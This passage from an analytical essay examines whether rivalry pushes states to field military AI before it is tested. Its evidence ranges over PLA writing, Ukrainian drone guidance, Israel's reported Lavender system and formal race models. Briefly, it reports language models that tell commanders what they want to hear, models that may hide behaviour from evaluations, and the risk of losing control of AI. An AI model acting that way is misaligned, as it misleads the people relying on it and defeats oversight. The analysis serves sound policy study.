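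More recent Chinese papers raise similar doubts about language models. Experts at a PLA artillery academy noted that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes produced what the Jamestown Foundation summarised as "unstable or high-risk tactical outputs", such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence institutes found that results were hard to reproduce under network stress and that the test samples were too small for statistical confidence, an objection that a careful American tester would also raise.

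In June 2026 a writer in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's own paper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", according to *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and training a model on users' ratings can encourage it. A commander who already favours an attack might get an assessment that leaves out the reasons against it. The writer added that armed forces were rapidly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming.

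*PLA Daily* has also insisted more often that people must stay in charge of AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that those asserting a human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That is a 3.4-fold increase, compared with a 2.6-fold increase in articles about AI in general. BusinessWorld notes that Chinese defence leaders have also publicly committed to keeping people in charge of weapons.

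Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without official approval, so Lim takes the articles as evidence of the institution's commitments, not of anyone's private beliefs. The articles also do not show what happens in a command post. Lim sees a contradiction between the doctrine and Xi's purges. By January 2026 Xi had removed five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, including the last two with substantial operational experience. If Xi hopes machines will make up for commanders he distrusts, China has a motive to field AI quickly that has little to do with the United States.

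Some Chinese units, by contrast, may be reluctant to use new systems. In May 2026 *PLA Daily* complained that some troops didn't trust new systems and that certain units stored advanced equipment like treasure instead of using it, according to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*. The paper named no units and did not say how common this was. It blamed poor training, but soldiers who have never seen a system work properly may also have good reason not to use it.

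Xi has asked for both speed and testing. At a Politburo session in July 2026, he called for more use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). Six months earlier, Hegseth had listed testing among the areas where blockers must be removed. The two speeches cast doubt on the idea that only Washington cares about testing, though they don't show that China tests more carefully than the United States.

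### Drones that finish the attack alone

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, using video from an onboard camera. Jammers can break the radio link, and hills or trees often block it as the drone descends towards its target. The pilot may therefore lose control in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack by itself. While the link works, the pilot marks a target. A small computer on the drone stores what the target looks like, finds the closest match in each new video frame, and steers to keep that match centred. The computer keeps steering if the link fails. But it can lose the target in smoke, for example, and lock on to a similar vehicle nearby, and without the link the pilot can't call off the attack.

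With this kind of guidance, a person has still chosen the target, as in the case the Pentagon's earlier directive allowed. Some makers also add a classifier so that the drone can look for targets itself. A classifier needs far more testing than a tracker, because a drone whose tracker fails will usually hit a field, while a faulty classifier may lead it to a school bus that no pilot selected.

Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need between one and two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

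Such a jump is possible even if the software flies no better than a pilot. Suppose 80 of every 100 drones get close to the target, but 60 of those lose their link in the last seconds and miss. If the software guides 54 of those 60 to the target, the hit rate rises from 20 to 74 per cent.

The estimate needs some caution because it doesn't come from a controlled trial in which similar drones attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Units may save their best drones for clear targets in good weather. The video also stops when the link fails, so seeing what happened requires a second drone overhead. A hit rate also doesn't show how often drones struck the wrong thing.

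This demand for autonomy comes more from the battlefield than from any theory of an arms race. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming will try almost anything that might get them through. Autonomy is one option, but both sides also fly drones controlled through a thin optical cable that unspools behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but the pilot stays in control to the end.

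The first Ukrainian units to use terminal guidance probably did so before anyone had a reliable estimate of its failure rate, which makes the deployment premature. But they could soon have gathered the missing evidence, because the guidance only had to beat drones that missed at least four times in five. If a unit scored eight hits in its first 16 attacks, it would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so well at the old 20 per cent hit rate. After 3,000 attacks, more than most test ranges could run, it could estimate a hit rate of 75 per cent to within about one and a half percentage points, provided the attacks were independent and the records honest.

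Wartime use can thus replace formal testing for this guidance task, where failures are frequent, mostly visible and not much worse than having no guidance. It is a poor substitute for testing a classifier that picks its own targets, whose worst mistakes may go unseen behind enemy lines. The enemy also keeps changing its jammers and decoys, so a hit rate measured in June may be wrong by August.

Much less is public about Russia. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets and is widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. They also list Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Geran-2, a long-range attack drone, as deployed. But their list includes systems that are merely unmanned, so being listed does not mean that a drone chooses targets.

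Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and described a computer found on board. Wreckage is better evidence than an advertisement, because a powerful computer is too expensive to fit without a reason. But it does not show how often the drone chose correctly, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Only Russia could supply the failure rate, and outsiders do not know whether its forces record one.

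### Whether China and Russia test less

American officials and advisers often assume that authoritarian rivals are less careful with military AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, judged in its 2021 final report that the Pentagon's procedures could produce safe and reliable autonomous weapons. It saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures.

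That claim is weaker than it may appear, because China and Russia keep their test procedures secret, and an outsider would see little evidence of rigorous testing whether or not they did any. The commission could reasonably point out that the United States publishes its directive on autonomous weapons while its rivals publish far less. This shows that the United States is more open, but a secretive army can still test its weapons carefully.

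Bresnick presents his findings as contrary to some American accounts of Chinese views, such as the commission's report. He shows that many Chinese experts dislike the idea of using untrustworthy AI in war. An analyst at the US Air Force's Air University had similarly judged that Chinese policymakers were wary of generative AI without careful testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. But a country can care about reliability and still test badly. In the same articles, the Chinese experts complain of missing standards and weak test methods, which gives the commission's claim some support.

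But Americans say similar things about their own government. Respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology survey complained that the US government had no independent way to test AI. Showing that China tests less than the United States would require comparable figures, such as the share of each country's new targeting programs that independent testers had tried under realistic conditions. No such figures are public for either country.

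The comparison is also out of date. Since 2021 the Pentagon has ordered deep cuts to its testing office and set up a board to waive requirements. Chinese language models have become much more capable, and the Pentagon's annual report found that they narrowed the gap with American models in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). PLA units may be tempted to use better models sooner, but the report's finding is about the models' performance, not how the PLA tests them.

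The PLA's task may be especially hard. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, who wanted to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, warned that the models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A PLA unit that downloads one of these models faces the same difficulty.

The claim that China is fielding AI ahead of testing remains unproven. The same claim is more plausible for Russia, because an army at war has strong reasons to skip formal trials and can learn from using the systems. Ukraine has the same reasons and probably skips trials too. Whether an army is at war may therefore matter more than whether it serves a democracy or a rival of one.

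### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an account of Israel's Lavender system based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that developers had trained it on information about known militants, and that it scored almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

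According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then approved the system for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The system reportedly wrongly marked police officers, rescue workers, relatives of militants, and someone who had been given a militant's old phone.

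The army rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Both sides agree that Lavender exists and brings together intelligence about people, but they disagree about whether officers treated its output as a decision.

If the officers are right that 10 per cent of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people attacked by mistake. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, or about 600 for each false alarm, so a program can make that many errors while being wrong about very few of the people it scores. Network defenders face the same problem when they search logs for rare events.

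Lavender is also a weaker example of premature deployment than many writers assume. The officers say the army measured an error rate of about 10 per cent before relying on the system. If it checked 300 names, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 14 per cent. The army would then have used the program knowing roughly how often it was wrong, which raises a moral and legal question more than one about testing. That error rate may be tolerable when analysts investigate the people listed, but it is very hard to defend when the army bombs them at home.

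The army may have known less than the figure implies. The officers said that commanders lowered the score needed to mark someone when they wanted more targets. A lower threshold adds people whose identification is less certain, so the error rate in the original sample would no longer apply. The checkers also had no independent way to confirm the names, only other intelligence, some of which may have come from the same phones and informants as the program's data.

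In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. This makes it more plausible that Israel had enough data to score a whole population, but it doesn't show how Lavender worked or how often it was wrong.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender as deployed, and Probasco and colleagues mention it alongside Maven as a decision-support system. Neither source adds independent evidence about its errors, and no outside body is known to have audited the 10 per cent figure. To determine how often Lavender erred, investigators would need the scores, the thresholds in force each day, the list of strikes that followed, and a reliable account of who the dead were. Israel holds the first three, but many of the dead may never be reliably identified.

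### Smaller wars as laboratories

Armed forces have tried out AI in combat in both Ukraine and Gaza. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argued in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) that researchers pay too little attention to wars of this kind, which include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state.

Their argument about laboratories has three steps. A smaller war lets armies try new systems and show the world that they work. The knowledge then spreads, and the researchers describe an exchange network already operating among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Finally, the great powers see what their rivals may soon have and speed up their own programmes. This could happen in many places, since 61 conflicts involving a state were under way in 2024, the most in records going back to 1946.

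The second step is well supported for hardware. Russia's Geran-2 is a version of the Iranian Shahed, and the American LUCAS is a copy of the same drone, so two great powers now have a weapon that proved itself in smaller wars. But they mainly copied a cheap airframe, which is little evidence of how learning software spreads.

The researchers' evidence on criminal groups has the same weakness. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, then reached 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but most of the rise came before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that only human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

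They judge it "likely" that smaller wars speed up military competition in AI, by which they mean they are confident about the direction of the effect, not its size. They add that whether faster competition makes a great-power war more probable depends on whether the new technology favours attackers or defenders. They also suggest that a smaller war could push armies to field AI systems they cannot properly control. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, partly because armies might still prefer weapons that behave predictably.

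Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that governments unsure of what their AI weapons can do may seek out conflicts to test them in. Governments do have this uncertainty, but even one that would welcome combat data is unlikely to start a war to get it. Sending weapons to a war already under way is much easier, and many governments have done so in Ukraine.

Wars can also make deployment less premature in other countries by showing how weapons perform in combat. The Switchblade's poor performance in Ukraine taught the Americans something about jamming that their initial tests had missed, without their having to suffer a defeat themselves. A foreign buyer can learn a lot from a full record of launches, including the failures. If it relies on promotional film of successful strikes, it may judge the weapon's reliability less accurately than before, because the weapon now seems proven.

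Drones that worked over eastern Ukraine might fail over the Taiwan Strait, even if their performance in Ukraine were fully documented. Ukrainian engineers can correct such failures within weeks because they are in daily contact with the units that fly the drones. A peacetime army that buys the same drone gets the software as it was on the day of sale, without the engineers who kept it working.

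## How rivalry between states could reduce testing

An army that keeps losing drones to jamming has an obvious reason to try an untested remedy. That reason doesn't apply to a state at peace, so the argument's third premise, that rivalry makes states field AI too early, needs separate support. People often call this rivalry an "AI arms race", but the phrase can refer to several kinds of competition, most of which don't require states to test less.

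### Four kinds of competition

In an arms race, rival states raise their military spending unusually fast in response to one another. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires that the growth come from the rivalry and not from domestic causes. The rivals must also have roughly comparable strength and closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. The usual examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear forces in the Cold War.

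Scharre concluded that military AI fails this test on spending. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of over $700 billion. That figure is six years old, and spending has very probably risen since, but it would have had to rise enormously for military AI to meet the test. If AI spending had doubled every year while the rest of the defence budget stayed at its 2020 level, total spending would first have grown by more than 10 per cent in the fifth year, when AI spending rose from $80 billion to $160 billion. AI would by then have taken nearly a fifth of the budget.

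However, Wallace's test may work poorly for software. Copying a program onto a thousand drones costs almost nothing, so two states could rush AI into service without much visible effect on their budgets.

A security dilemma is broader than an arms race. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, if a country builds software to find submarines near its ports, a neighbour that relies on submarines to deter an attack feels less secure and builds something in response. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI much better than "arms race" does.

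He also reports an objection from another political scientist, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself, since it may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes from the rival's response, which may leave both states with the same balance of power after spending more, or with a nastier kind of war. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

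States also compete to adopt AI sooner and use it better than each other. AI is more like electricity than a missile, so most of this competition takes place in factories, hospitals and offices. A state could even compete by testing more, because troops adopt equipment faster when they trust it.

The premise depends on a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals each cut testing or safeguards for fear that the others will field their systems first. This can happen without rapid growth in spending, and even if one side has misjudged the other. Scharre feared that belief in an arms race would lead to such a race to the bottom, and in Foreign Affairs (2019) he had already ranked it as a greater danger than falling behind.

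### Why superiority does not bring control

States usually want a lead in military technology because a superior force deters attack. Richard Danzig accepted this in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), but he denied that superiority is the same as security. The threat of retaliation can deter people from attacking, but it cannot prevent a software fault.

Danzig added that new technology almost always spreads soon after someone invents it. Some states that acquire it will have lower standards than the United States and less money for safety. Their systems will also interact in ways no designer planned. The number of pairs of forces whose machines might interact badly rises from one when two states field autonomous systems to 45 when ten do. He concluded that the pursuit of superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody can reliably estimate.

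His point about deterrence is hard to dispute. It is less clear that going slower would make the United States safer, because other states might invent and spread the same things anyway. He also assumes that others will have lower standards, and there is too little public evidence on Chinese testing to confirm this.

Danzig wanted the US armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems that people can recover when they fail. He didn't ask the United States to give up its lead, but he wanted it to help its opponents keep control of their own systems, even if that made their weapons better, because an accident with a Chinese system could start a war that Americans would have to fight.

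### A game between two states

A simple game shows how two sensible governments could both cut testing and both regret it. In the game, states A and B are each close to finishing an AI targeting system, and each can either test its system fully or field it early. A lead is worth 10 points, parity 0, and lagging behind −10. Fielding early subtracts 4 points for expected accidents from the state that does it, and 2 from its rival, because some accidents do damage across the border.

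| | B tests | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −12, B: 6 |
| A fields early | A: 6, B: −12 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by fielding early and 0 by testing. If B fields early, A gets −6 by also fielding early and −12 by testing. Fielding early is 6 points better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both field early and get −6, although each would have got 0 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

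Both governments in this example know exactly how much harm accidents will do, and neither is careless. They would still field early if accidents harmed only the state that caused them, and each would end up with −4.

The result depends on the size of the expected loss from accidents. Fielding a system early improves a state's relative position by 10 points whatever its rival does, either from parity to a lead or from lagging to parity. A state therefore gains from fielding early only if its own expected loss from accidents is below 10 points. If that loss were 12 points, each state would do better to test, even if it knew that its rival would not.

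This gives governments two different reasons to cut testing. If the true loss from accidents is 4 points, they cut it because of rivalry, since a state that tests while its rival doesn't ends up worse off. If the true loss is 12 points but both governments believe it is 4, both field early out of ignorance and lose 14 points. If they learned the true loss, each would do better to test regardless of what its rival did, so both would test and lose nothing, even without an agreement. A government that can't estimate its system's reliability doesn't know which situation it is in.

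Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues objected that armed forces want weapons that work. In the game so far, an untested system always delivers its full advantage. Suppose instead that it works with probability q and otherwise leaves its owner no better off. Fielding it early then gains an average of 10q points and loses 4, so it is worthwhile only if the system has a better than 40 per cent chance of working. The objection therefore holds for very unreliable systems, which even a state in a race has good reason to hold back. But a system could easily pass that threshold and still make serious mistakes.

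Armed forces also tolerate accidents more than most employers do. According to Scharre, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, almost 32 per cent of all deaths in the forces. Commanders regret such deaths but regard some of them as part of preparing for war. They may view a new system's occasional failures the same way.

States compete for years, which gives them some chance of avoiding the outcome in which both field systems early. Suppose each state tests its systems until the other cheats by fielding early, and then fields early in every later round. A state that cheats gains 6 points once and loses 6 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if a state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But this strategy requires each state to find out whether the other has tested, and armed forces keep most test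 records secret. The strategy also works badly if a government expects a war next month, because it will care less about later rounds.

The numbers are invented. They show that rivalry can reduce testing even when no one acts foolishly, but they are not evidence that the United States and China are in this position.

### Hostility and information

Researchers have built more elaborate models to study what would make such a race more or less dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability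 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

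se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

(If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or they dislike each other more, and more precautions when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

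| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | No capabilities known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the danger in every case compared. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Knowing only their own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on the level of enmity and how much skill matters.

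If the same holds for armed forces, intelligence reports that a rival has almost caught up could lead to less testing. States could still follow Scharre's advice to be more open about how they test, because the information that does harm in the model is about capability. A state could publish its testing procedures without revealing how good its targeting software is, although a rival might learn something from them.

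The percentages are not forecasts. The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas two armies would keep competing after one of them built a better tank classifier. It also assumes that every team knows how much danger each cut in safety adds, which testers of learning systems struggle to determine.

### When one rival is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that can learn more about a technology as they compete. Each state starts with limited knowledge and has some chance of learning more in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race but also raises the risk of disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without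 any risk of disaster.

The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity and lies between 0 and 1. Both states get −1 if a disaster occurs, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

A simplified calculation shows why the state that is behind matters so much. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it gambles on what it has now, it wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses as before. Gambling is the better choice when

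p × e > d × (1 − e)

If the state has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, it gambles when enmity is above 0.2. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent and the chance of disaster is the same, it gambles only when enmity is above about 0.67.

Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader can hope to win honestly. A runner who is a little way behind is the most tempted to cheat by cutting across the grass. In their full model, a trailing state that is hostile and fairly capable is therefore dangerous, and the risk of disaster falls if it catches up. Greater hostility never lowers the risk, but a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

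A laggard's recklessness can also lead the front-runner to take more risks, because a disaster would hurt both states. The front-runner may field its own system early to end the race before the laggard causes one. It has no such motive if accidents hurt only the state responsible, as many do. As an example, Stafford and colleagues cite Danzig's figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets around the Second World War. But the main results also hold for such accidents, because each state still fears losing.

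The United States limits exports of advanced chips to keep China behind. In the model, this could make a disaster less likely, by leaving China with little chance of winning, or more likely, by leaving it desperate but still capable. Nobody has measured enmity between the two countries on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model can't predict which effect the limits will have. Stafford and colleagues caution against using it to decide whether to widen or narrow the gap. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity, or to dissuade both sides from using the riskiest technology.

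Their other main result is that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states use the most powerful version at every stage of the race if each use carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Just above 17 per cent, the laggard holds back and the leader uses the weaker version unless the laggard draws level. Reducing the chance from 18 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Any further reduction would lower the overall risk.

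A modest improvement in reliability can lead to more accidents if it makes people bolder than they should be. A drone with a 20 per cent chance of hitting its own side on each mission will probably stay in storage and hurt nobody. If engineers cut the chance to 10 per cent and commanders then send it on 50 missions, they should expect five such accidents. Testing is still useful because commanders can learn from it how dangerous a drone is and may then leave it in storage.

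### What past programmes show

The models assume that rivalry affects decisions about risk, so evidence for that has to come from history. Stafford and colleagues begin with the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it feared that Germany was building one. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945.

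The case is good evidence that rivalry can lead a state to start a dangerous programme. It is weaker evidence that rivalry led to the decision to carry out the test, because the programme began in response to Germany, which had surrendered in May 1945, before the test. The United States was still fighting Japan, but Japan was nowhere near having a bomb.

The V-22 Osprey shows that officials can cut testing even without a rival. The Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. If it descends too fast while moving slowly forward, one rotor can enter its own disturbed air, a condition called vortex ring state, and lose lift before the other. The pilot can then lose control. The original plan was to test the aircraft's handling under 103 conditions, including some that might produce vortex ring state.

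The Osprey programme cut the number of planned test flights to 49 to save money and time, and its crews completed 33. Lewis reported these figures for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The missing flights included some at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy load. In April 2000, an Osprey entered a vortex ring state and crashed at Marana, Arizona, killing 19 service members.

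Investigators blamed pilot error. The crew had descended far faster than the flight manual's limit of 800 feet a minute at 40 knots, and a Marine Corps source told Lewis that no aircraft could have handled such conditions. The 70 missing tests might therefore not have saved anyone, but they might have shown how little margin the crew had, and pilots could have trained accordingly.

The motive for the cuts is clearer than their effect. According to Scharre, the programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline" had mattered more than doing all the testing possible. No other country was about to field a similar aircraft. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* later concluded that the Osprey was not ready for full-rate production, and the Pentagon postponed that production. So American oversight did work in the end, although four crashes during development had killed 30 service members.

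Testing would not have solved all of the Osprey's problems. Another one crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people aboard, and GAO has told Congress that the aircraft's novel design contributes to persistent safety problems. Likewise, testing might not have solved all the problems of a learning system that performs badly long after its testers have finished.

The Osprey programme dropped tests because of a funding deadline, so a programme may well do the same if a rival puts pressure on its schedule. But since a deadline alone was enough, somebody who sees a military AI programme dropping tests can't infer that a foreign rival is the reason. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise attributes part of the risk of military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, and those flaws would exist even without military competition from China.

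Officials' explanations don't settle whether rivalry is the reason for faster deployment. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum justified speed by describing military AI as a race, but he would have had reason to do so even if he mainly wanted to overcome a slow bureaucracy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes politicians and industry lobbyists who invoke China to oppose regulation of AI companies at home. Firms that want contracts or lighter rules also have reason to cite China, whether or not it is relevant.

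However, rivalry can reduce testing even when it is only an excuse, as when an official waives a test because of a Chinese threat that a vendor invented. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing similar programmes with and without a foreign competitor and counting the tests each one dropped. Nobody appears to have done this for military AI. The premise that rivalry reduces testing is therefore plausible for states at peace, but its supporters have mainly shown that rivalry could have this effect.

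### The case for moving faster

Falling behind is also dangerous, as the history of industry suggests. According to Scharre, China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactures in 1790 and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent and China 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land, and the people they conquered would have taken little comfort from knowing that their own governments had introduced steam engines carefully.

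The risk of falling behind, as China did over a century, is a good reason for a country to adopt AI throughout its economy and armed forces. It is a much weaker reason to skip a particular test, because a proper trial of a targeting program might take only a few months, and a state does not get ahead by adopting software that fails.

Another argument is that a lead gives a state time to be cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a version that Leopold Aschenbrenner put forward in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. The same reasoning applies to ordinary weapons. If testing takes six months, a state that is nine months ahead can finish its tests and still field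 its weapon first, but one that is only three months ahead has to choose between the two.

The arithmetic is sound, but Rendall and colleagues doubt several of the assumptions. China might attack before the United States achieved superintelligence, or refuse to accept American rules afterwards. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. And the leading state has to want to use its lead for safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

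That last doubt matters most for weapons that exist today. A lead gives a state time for testing, but its officials may use that time to extend the lead, especially if their superiors track the speed of deployment, as Hegseth does. In Stafford's model, a lead that makes the leader more careful may also make a desperate rival less careful.

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to build superintelligence carries three risks: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. The third risk is closest to premature deployment. They argue that a race leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. Their essay gives reasons to believe that rivalry could reduce testing, but it contains no formal model, measurements, or evidence about military testing.

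Dangerous systems could also be deployed by states that don't fear one another. If several states each judge for themselves whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five states each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous system safe. If their judgements are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will field it.

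### Whether there is a race to win

Some critics think it is a mistake to call military competition in AI a race. Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race had a finish line, because one country could put people on the Moon first. Competition in military AI has no equivalent finish line. A state that gains an advantage this year has to defend it next year, and it could make the advantage permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival.

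This is a fair criticism of the two formal models, both of which end when somebody wins. It applies less to the two-state game, which only requires that a lead be worth something. But Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads in AI don't last, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, without explaining in detail how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

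A lead is worth less if fielding a system early shows a rival what to copy. Suppose that in the two-state game a state gains only 3 points by leading and loses only 3 by lagging. A state that fields early still loses 4 points to accidents, so both states do better to test.

Leaks may not reduce the value of a lead that far. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making equipment have stayed ahead for decades, because their advantage depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy. Military AI relies partly on models, which a spy can steal quickly, but also on drone factories and brigades that have practised with the drones, which a spy can't steal. A short lead may also be decisive if a war breaks out while it lasts. And a state that steals a model may not become more cautious, since it may not get the records of how the model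 failed in testing.

Other critics doubt that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States hasn't always acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. These points concern superintelligence, and China could be competing hard in military AI without racing to build that. The PLA's procurement notices show that it wants AI for decision support and for controlling drones.

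Both groups of critics fear that talk of a race could start one. That could not happen in the original game, because each state fields early whatever it expects its rival to do. It could happen if states dread lagging more than they value leading. Suppose that a lead is worth only 3, because rivals soon copy it, but lagging is still worth −10, because a war might come before the lagging state catches up. If B tests, A now gets 0 by testing and −1 by fielding early, so it tests. If B fields early, A gets −12 by testing and −6 by fielding early, so it fields early too.

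Each state's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a chance b that B will field early, it expects −12b from testing and −1 − 5b from fielding early. Testing is better for A only if b is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. Two governments that would both prefer to test could therefore both field early because each thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the other would.

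The two versions of the game call for different remedies. In the first, reassurance alone would achieve nothing, because a state that was certain its rival was testing would still gain 6 points by fielding its system early. In the second, states could restore testing by convincing each other that they are doing it, and speeches about winning a race would make that harder.

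## Whether human supervision can catch failures and prevent escalation

Even if rivalry leads states to field systems they haven't tested properly, the systems may do little harm as long as people catch their mistakes. The argument's fourth premise is that people will not do this reliably. This premise is about people more than software, so some of the best evidence comes from weapons older than modern machine learning.

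### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. When a person is in the loop, the weapon waits for approval before attacking. When a person is on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person stops it. When everyone is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because an enemy has jammed the radio link.

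Some weapons can switch between these arrangements. The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of experience with such air defences, much of it as an Army psychologist. He writes that the military required "positive human control" of them but never clearly defined it. In practice, he writes, it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

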